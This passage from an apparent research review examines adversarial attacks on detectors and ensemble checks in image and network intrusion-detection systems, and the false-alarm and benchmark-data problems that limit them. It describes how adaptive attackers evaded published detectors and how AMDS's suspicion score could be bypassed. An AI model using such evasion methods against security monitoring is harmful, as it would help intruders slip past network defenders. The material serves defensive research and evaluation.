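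In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows its type but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it. When the first attacker used a strong method, six of the ten detectors were already much less effective than their designers had believed.

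One of those designs applied a chain of support vector machines to the activations of a network's hidden layers. DLL-IDS and Pawlicki's forest also take their input from inside the deep model. The paper that introduced the chain reported that its first support vector machine caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, that machine caught 62% of altered digits and wrongly flagged 37% of genuine ones. The full chain wrongly flagged 92% of genuine digits.

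Keeping the parameters secret from the attacker did not help much either. Another defence trained the classifier to put adversarial images in an extra class. An attacker who trained a copy of this classifier on different data fooled the original 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random neurons switched off and measured how much the answers varied. MANDA's noise check relies on a similar idea. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the whole system, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then changed the objective their attack optimised, and it evaded the detector 98% of the time. The changes to the images had to be about five times larger on CIFAR-10, but a person still couldn't see them. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported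 that the defence withstood an adaptive attacker.

They also found that one detector flagged altered handwritten digits because the attacks had changed pixels at the border, which are nearly always blank in genuine digits. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. A traffic detector could likewise learn to recognise attacks by their negative byte counts or fractional packet counts, which would not help against an intruder who sends real packets.

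**Combined defences.** *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. One of its three cases, feature squeezing, is close to the mismatch rule. It runs the same network on an image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy on digits against an attacker unaware of the defence.

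He and colleagues evaded feature squeezing on every image they tried, from a sample of up to 100 for each data set. On CIFAR-10, the average disagreement score was lower for the altered images (0.168) than for genuine ones (0.225). A low score is therefore weak evidence that an input is genuine if the attacker knows how the system computes it. However, feature squeezing compares a network with itself, so a forest should provide a more independent check.

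Their third case combined three detectors that different groups had designed separately, and flagged an image if any of them did. The attacker needed changes 60% larger than for an undefended network, but the changes were still invisible. The next table shows why the combination added so little, giving the share of adversarial images made to evade one detector that also evaded another.

| Made to evade | Also evaded Gong's detector | Also evaded Metzen's | Also evaded Feinman's |
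|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector was almost redundant, because nearly every input that evaded either of the other two detectors evaded it as well. If one of two models is much easier to fool than the other, using both gives little more protection than using the stronger one alone.

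*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, but adversarial examples still existed for most of those seven. This bears directly on Alkhowaiter and colleagues' immunity hypothesis, which relies on the forest having no gradient.

One of the seven was the dimensionality detector of Ma and colleagues, on which DLL-IDS's detector is based. They did not intend it as a defence, but they had tried to evade it and reported 0% success. Their attack failed because the measure depends on which points are an input's nearest neighbours. Those change as the input moves, so the gradient points in the wrong direction.

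An attacker could ignore the detector and still get past it. The detector could hardly tell unaltered images from images computed to make the classifier wrong with high confidence. It passed 98% of the former as genuine and 97% of the latter.

Yuan and colleagues reply that the measure is more reliable on their smaller network, but this remains untested. *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests that a high dimension may be a by-product of certain attacks, and a smaller network would not obviously change that.

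By 2020, most new defences came with an adaptive test, meaning a test against an attacker who knows the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, one of them for speech recognition, and circumvented them all without new techniques. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results. The original tests had usually reused an attack built for another defence or stopped the attack too early.

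For example, one defence trained several networks to disagree with each other on the wrong classes, in the hope that no single change would fool them all. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Running a standard attack until it stopped improving cut that to 10%, and repeating the attack and adding a different method cut it to 0%. The accuracy of another group of networks, which used error-correcting codes, fell from 57% to under 5%. Training for diversity is a more deliberate attempt at independence than choosing a different type of model, but it didn't protect these groups. However, all their members were neural networks.

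Some defences kept part of their accuracy. The accuracy of one detector with its own form of adversarial training fell only from 55% to 37%, but standard adversarial training did better. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. AutoAttack, a collection of standard attacks, only partly broke two defences that Tramèr's team broke completely.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

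Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered input is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector just has to notice that something is wrong. In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust at distance ε on an input if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or refuses. The mismatch rule fits this definition of a detector because it refuses whenever the two models disagree.

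Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search the inputs within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that input.

If an attacker moves an input x by at most ε/2, to x̂, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂ and therefore at most ε from x. The detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance, so the resulting label is correct. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

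Neither construction is practical, because searching every nearby input can take far too long. Tramèr uses them to judge whether claims about detectors are plausible. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that robust image classifiers are limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power. A paper that reports an excellent detector therefore also claims, usually unintentionally, that an excellent robust classifier is possible.

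Tramèr checked fourteen published image detectors in this way. For twelve of them, the claims implied classifiers well beyond the best known at the time. Two of the rivals in Alkhowaiter and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison are among the twelve:

| Detector | Data | Claimed accuracy with detection, at ε | Best known classifier, at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | At least 99% | 72% |
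| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |

A claim of this kind could be true, but that would be a major advance in classification. It more likely comes from testing against fixed attacks, which Tramèr gives as the main reason for such claims.

Given this result, a claim that a pair of models detects altered traffic near-perfectly at some budget would be suspicious if neither model comes close to withstanding a direct attack at half that budget. Detection at ε = 0.4 would not be suspicious, because Zaro's forest already classified nearly all altered malicious flows correctly at ε = 0.2.

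The proof assumes that the distance between two inputs is the same in both directions. Intruders can often add packets to a flow but can't remove the ones that do the harm, so the theorem applies better to tests that change feature rows than to changes in real traffic.

### AMDS, an adaptive test on traffic

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, treat disagreement between models as a warning sign and test the result against an attacker who knows the whole system. AMDS has six classifiers: a decision tree, a random forest, two forms of gradient boosting, a logistic regression and a small neural network. It combines three signals, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

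score = α · entropy + β · disagreement + γ · anomaly

Entropy measures how uncertain the six models are together. Disagreement measures how much their probabilities vary between models, averaged over the classes. Anomaly measures how far the flow lies from benign training traffic, allowing for correlations between features. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1, and Olukola and Rahimi fit them to known adversarial examples.

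AMDS first lets through any flow on which the six models are confident and agree, which was 76.5% of flows in the test. For the rest, it uses the anomaly signal to estimate the type of attack. An anomaly above 0.5 suggests a broad shift in the traffic's features, and a lower one suggests a gradient attack. It then recomputes the score with weights for that type of attack. If the score is still high, AMDS gives more weight to the models that did best against such attacks.

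On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with seven classes of traffic, AMDS classified 84.8% of altered flows correctly, against 80.9% for a plain vote of the same six models. All of the gain came from two attacks that add random noise or a fixed shift to every feature. On the five gradient-type attacks, AMDS did slightly worse than the plain vote, at 91.0% against 92.5%. On UNSW-NB15, AMDS did no better than the plain vote, at 52.7% against 52.9%.

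The adaptive test used two attacks designed to cause a wrong label and lower the suspicion score at the same time. Olukola and Rahimi report 94.4% accuracy and a 4.2% attack success rate under the stronger attack. They caution that testing two variants does not provide a formal guarantee, and that a more sophisticated adversary might find strategies they didn't explore. The full results, in per cent, justify more caution.

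| Attack | Accuracy, plain vote | Accuracy, AMDS | Altered flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| PGD | 95.5 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| PGD, with a limit on total change | 83.4 | 80.5 | 14.0 |
| First adaptive attack | 97.9 | 96.1 | 5.0 |
| Second adaptive attack | 95.8 | 94.4 | 3.1 |

The plain vote, which has no defence, did better than AMDS in every row. An attack that hardly affects the undefended models can't show that the defence works. The reported success rates, 2.1% for the first adaptive attack and 4.2% for the second, equal the plain vote's error rates. AMDS's error rates were 3.9% and 5.6%, compared with 3.7% on unaltered traffic.

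In this test, Olukola and Rahimi set the suspicion score's threshold to flag 10% of unaltered flows, but it flagged only 3.1% of flows from the stronger adaptive attack and 2.4% of flows from ordinary FGSM. Elsewhere they report an AUC of 0.943 for the score against FGSM, which is compatible with the 2.4% only if the threshold flagged fewer than 6% of unaltered flows in this test.

Neither adaptive attack lowered the suspicion score, probably because the search was too weak, as with Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt. Olukola and Rahimi suggest instead that lowering three signals while keeping the wrong label may impose conflicting demands. For an intruder who wants malicious traffic to pass as benign, however, those demands seem aligned. If all six models confidently label a flow benign, entropy and disagreement are both low, and moving the flow closer to benign traffic reduces the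 anomaly signal. A stronger attack could also aim for flows on which all six models confidently agree, since AMDS lets those through without computing the score.

### What each study assumed

The next table lists the tests in which one part of a system checks another. Its last column shows whether the researchers attacked the check itself.

| Study | What the attacker knew of the main model | What the attacker knew of the check | Attack on the check |
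|---|---|---|---|
| Alkhowaiter and colleagues (images) | Everything | That some check existed, but not which | None |
| Yuan and colleagues (DLL-IDS) | Everything | Nothing | None |
| Pawlicki | Everything | Nothing | None |
| Debicha and colleagues (TAD) | Everything | Nothing | None |
| Wang and colleagues (MANDA) | Everything | The noise check, in one test | Noise check only |
| Soltani and colleagues | A neural network and some classical models | Nothing | None |
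| *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks* | Its type and input features | Nothing | None |
| Olukola and Rahimi (AMDS) | Everything | Everything | Two variants |

Most of these attackers correspond to the weakest of Carlini and Wagner's three attacker types. The 2026 detectors for autoencoder-based systems also assume this type, as their designers state, conceding that an adaptive attacker could degrade performance. AMDS is the only system in the table that faced an attack on all its parts, and that attack was weak.

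### Ways a check can fail

In the published failures, the attacker fools both models, fools the detector of altered inputs, or deliberately makes the models disagree. The evidence for the first two kinds of failure depends on whether the attacker was trying to evade the check.

| Failure | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A change computed against one model also fools the other | Demonstrated on traffic | Alatawi's forest missed at least 65% of the flows that fooled the surrogate |
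| An attack aimed at several models fools all of them | Demonstrated on images | He and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues, on groups of neural networks |
| The detector of altered inputs misses an unfamiliar attack | Demonstrated on traffic | TAD's detectors, trained only on FGSM, did no better than guessing on Carlini-Wagner examples |
| An attacker who knows the detector evades it | Demonstrated on images | Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors |
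| An attacker provokes mismatches to cause false alarms | Only argued | Yuan and colleagues' objection to MANDA |

Which failure matters most depends on how the system combines its parts. If a forest classifies every flow and either model can raise an alert, an intruder always has to fool the forest. By contrast, an intruder can get past DLL-IDS in two ways. One is to fool the deep model without triggering the detector, in which case the robustness of label spreading is irrelevant. The other is to trigger the detector and fool label spreading, which works even if the deep model classified the flow correctly.

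Provoked mismatches are the least studied of these failures. The nearest evidence concerns single models or whole systems, such as the altered benign flows that DLL-IDS labelled malicious. In principle, a second model makes this attack easier if either model alone can raise an alert, because the attacker needs to cause a false alarm in only one of them and can choose whichever is easier to fool.

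## False alarms and the limits of benchmark data

A classical checker runs even on the many days when nobody is trying to fool the deep model. On those days it may catch ordinary malicious flows that the deep model missed. It also adds false alarms, which can be numerous because benign flows vastly outnumber malicious ones on most networks.

### One million flows in a day

Suppose a network carries one million flows in a day and 100 of them are malicious, none altered to evade detection. The deep model catches 90 of the 100 and raises false alerts on 0.1% of benign flows, about 1,000. The classical model disagrees with it on 1% of benign flows, about 10,000. In 500 of these cases, the deep model raises a false alert and the classical model correctly labels the flow benign. In the other 9,500, only the classical model labels the benign flow malicious. Among the malicious flows, the classical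 model catches 8 of the 10 that the deep model misses, but misses 4 of the 90 that the deep model catches.

The mismatch rule therefore flags about 10,000 flows, of which only 12 are malicious. If staff spend five minutes on each flow that the classical model alone calls malicious, they need about 790 hours to find eight intrusions. The mismatch rate could also be higher than 1%, since two models that each wrongly flag 1% of benign flows could disagree on up to 2% of them.

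Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem to show that any intrusion detector has this problem. The probability that an alarm indicates a real intrusion is

P(I | A) = P(I)·P(A | I) / [P(I)·P(A | I) + P(not I)·P(A | not I)]

Here I means that a record belongs to an intrusion and A means that it raises an alarm, so P(A | I) is recall and P(A | not I) is the false positive rate. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each, so P(I) is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to the alarms.

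Recall affects the share of alarms that are real much less than the false positive rate does. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers that share only from about 67% to 58%. A second model that can raise alerts on its own increases recall but also adds false alarms, and the extra recall is usually not worth them when intrusions are this rare.

Axelsson's rates were assumptions, and the share of malicious traffic varies. A port scan or a flood can produce over 100,000 flows in a day, too many for 10,000 false alarms to hide. But staff would notice such an attack even if the deep model detected only some of those flows, so checking its decisions with a classical model helps least when malicious traffic is most common.

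### What to do with a flagged flow

When an input is suspect, the image system of Alkhowaiter and colleagues withholds its label, MANDA rejects the flow as altered, and DLL-IDS has a classical model classify it. An operator can also raise an alert whenever either model labels a flow malicious. The table applies these choices to the invented day, assuming that a mismatch marks a flow as suspect.

| Rule | Malicious flows with an alert | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
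|---|---|---|---|
| Deep model alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Alert if either model labels the flow malicious | 98 | 10,500 | 0.9% |
| Classical model decides every mismatch | 94 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Discard every mismatch | 86 | 500 | 14.7% |

Discarding mismatches produces the fewest false alarms, but it defeats the purpose of the check. An altered flow that fools the deep model but not the classical one is a mismatch, so the system would discard it without an alert. If the system blocked mismatched traffic instead of only ignoring its copy, it would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate connections a day.

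If there are two classes and the classical model decides every mismatch, the system's answer is always the classical model's answer, so the deep model contributes nothing. DLL-IDS avoids this by using a separate detector to choose which flows go to label spreading. Its clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but at that rate it would make 4,000 more mistakes per million flows.

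Staff could inspect the flagged flows by hand. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, suggests this for conflicting alerts from several specialised models, but leaves open whether combining their alerts reduces false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding, as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. An operator could similarly wait until one machine has caused several mismatches. This would help less if mismatches cluster, because a harmless program that the classical model misclassifies once will probably be misclassified every time it runs.

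The most direct remedy is a stricter threshold for the classical model. The model would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to add only about ten false alerts on the invented day. Zaro's forest, the strongest checker in the traffic literature, had a threshold set for a rate of 1 in 100, and its recall could be much lower at a rate a thousand times smaller.

A forest probably needs little computing power. One million flows a day is about 12 a second, and a forest of 100 trees with 20 levels makes at most 2,000 comparisons per flow. Measured running times are harder to find, and there are none for DLL-IDS. elShehaby and Matrawy say most defences against gradient attacks require a lot of computation, but this is a general judgement, not a measurement of a second model. Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *SoK*, say research on these detectors often neglects hardware, among other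 factors. They retested existing methods on four hardware platforms and concluded that published research gives little basis for estimating the practical value of machine learning for intrusion detection.

### Errors in the data sets

The false positive rates in these calculations would have to come from tests, and most tests use data sets with known errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read the source code of CICFlowMeter and examined the raw traffic of CIC-IDS2017. A TCP connection closes only when both sides have sent a closing packet, but CICFlowMeter ended each flow at the first one. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the data set.

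A random forest learned to recognise the fragments by features that reflected how the attack tools worked and were unrelated to the harm. Such fragments can make a classical checker look better than it is, because trees separate small, exact differences in counts and sizes very well. They can also make two models look more reliable together than they are, since both may learn the same irrelevant pattern and then agree.

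Other errors made the forest look worse than it was. The data set's makers labelled flows by address and time, so a connection from an attacking machine counted as malicious even if it carried no data. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows and relabelled the empty connections as attempts. The number of botnet flows fell from 1,956 to 738, and the forest's F1 on them rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Under the original labels, a checker that called an empty connection benign would have been marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The forest's overall accuracy was 99% on both versions, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

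One of the staged intrusions was faulty. The largest malicious class, with about 41% of the malicious flows, came from a flooding tool that should have kept the server's connections open. The version used for the data set sent requests to close the connections, which made the flood ineffective. A high score on this class is therefore weak evidence that a detector would recognise a working flood of the same kind.

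In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found further errors in the attack staging, features, documentation and labels of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They concluded that the errors call the findings of numerous publications into question, and released corrected data. The tests of DLL-IDS and AMDS used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so the errors may affect their figures if those tests used the original files.

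### Features that give the answer away

A data set can be unrealistic even if its labels are correct. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports questionable design choices in all seven data sets it examines. In CIC-IDS2017, for example, every flood attack targeted the same web page, so the server's replies were nearly all the same size, and no replies in the benign traffic were that size.

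The limits of benchmark data make it hard to tell whether a deep model is needed. Flood and colleagues compared LUCID, a convolutional network that reads ten features from each of a flow's first ten packets, with a random forest that used three features in total. Both reached an F1 of 0.997 on the floods. That score overstates the ability of both models, because neither had to distinguish a flood from a busy but legitimate website.

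In UNSW-NB15, a few features that depend on how the test network was set up separate malicious from benign flows with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues changed such features by a simple rule, without access to any model, and compared the result with the constrained attack that Sheatsley and colleagues published in 2020. The simple rule succeeded against a decision tree every time, while the constrained attack, which Sheatsley's team computed against neural networks and then tried on the tree, succeeded 16.6% of the time.

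This tree would therefore have looked like a good checker in a test that used only transferred examples. Both the simple rule and the tree would probably work less well on a real network, where no such features give the answer away.

Timestamps can cause the same problem, and may have done so for Raj and colleagues' forest. Flood and colleagues retested CADE, a system that detects traffic unlike its training data, on three kinds of intrusion in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Without the timestamp, its F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.12 for password guessing and from almost 1 to 0.05 for infiltration. On corrected data, also without the timestamp, its F1 was above 0.99 for infiltration and zero for password guessing. The data errors and the timestamp had distorted the scores in different directions, so removing only one of them would not have given a trustworthy result.

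Few researchers check for any of this. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers, most from leading conferences, that used the seven data sets, and found that almost none had inspected the raw traffic.

### Traffic that changes

Networks change as people install new programs and intruders adopt new tools. A random split of one data set doesn't reflect this change, because it puts near-copies of the same traffic in both the training and the test data. Campos measured the effect by holding out whole intrusion campaigns for testing. Some test days included tools the model had never seen. Campos also trained forests on one data set and tested them on the other. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published recall and either balanced accuracy or precision. Where Campos tried several tree depths, the table uses the depth with the best F1.

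| Random forest, malicious or benign | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random split | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017, whole campaigns held out | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | 88.8% | 2.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, campaigns held out | 68.6% | 14.2% |
| Trained on 2017 data, tested on 2018 | 68.3% | 10.9% |
| Trained on 2018 data, tested on 2017 | 40.1% | 8.5% |

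The first two rows differ in more than the split, because in the second Campos also limited the depth of the trees and trained on fewer benign flows. Still, the contrast with the corrected data suggests that errors in CIC-IDS2017 caused much of the collapse. Gradient boosting did even better on the corrected data, with an F1 of 0.949.

All of these false positive rates are too high for a checker. The forest in the third row has a precision of 92% in Campos's test, where about a quarter of the flows are malicious. On the invented day, with 100 malicious flows in a million, it would raise about 24,000 false alerts, and fewer than 1 alert in 250 would be real. The rates in the last two rows would produce roughly 85,000 to 109,000 false alerts.

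Campos tested no deep models, so these results cannot show whether a deep model and a forest would fail on the same new traffic. Zaro's forest caught many more of the held-out intrusions than the convolutional network did, which suggests that a forest can still help with new attacks. Changes in benign traffic are more likely to hurt, because two models that agree on familiar flows have no particular reason to agree on a new program's flows. The mismatch rate measured at installation may therefore rise with time. Retraining would lower it again, but Campos points out that retraining needs labelled data and adds work, and with secondary verification the operator has two models to retrain.

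Retraining may also make a detector harder to evade. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is even less practical against detectors whose models change over time. An attacker who modifies traffic to evade last month's model can't be sure that it will evade this month's.

### Whether real attackers compute their changes

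Defences with these drawbacks protect mainly against intruders who alter their traffic to fool a model, and there is little evidence that any intruders compute the alterations. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples low priority. In a conference presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

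They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages that had left a security company's deep-learning detector uncertain in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". The evidence is limited because phishing pages are not network traffic and an incident database cannot contain an evasion that nobody noticed.

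*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, most of them from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE. It found that academics had carried out some of the attacks without malice, and that others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. In 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy reported no concrete evidence that gradients had been used in a real evasion of an intrusion detector, but they cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this and not a new search.

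Deployed systems also differ from the ones in these tests. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are parts of larger systems. Apruzzese and colleagues give Facebook's spam filter as an example. Its first layers block attacks that arrive in bulk, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. An attacker has to get past every layer and receives no immediate feedback. Secondary verification usually reverses this order, with the deep model classifying everything first.

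Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This is a good argument for secondary verification, even though nobody has yet shown that it withstands a strong attack on both models at once. But the usual tests give the attacker the deep model's gradients, which an intruder with limited knowledge is unlikely to have.

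elShehaby and Matrawy consider blind changes, made without any model or queries, the most practical attacks on these detectors. Classical models can fail against such changes too, as ordinary random forests did in the 2019 botnet experiment of Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues.
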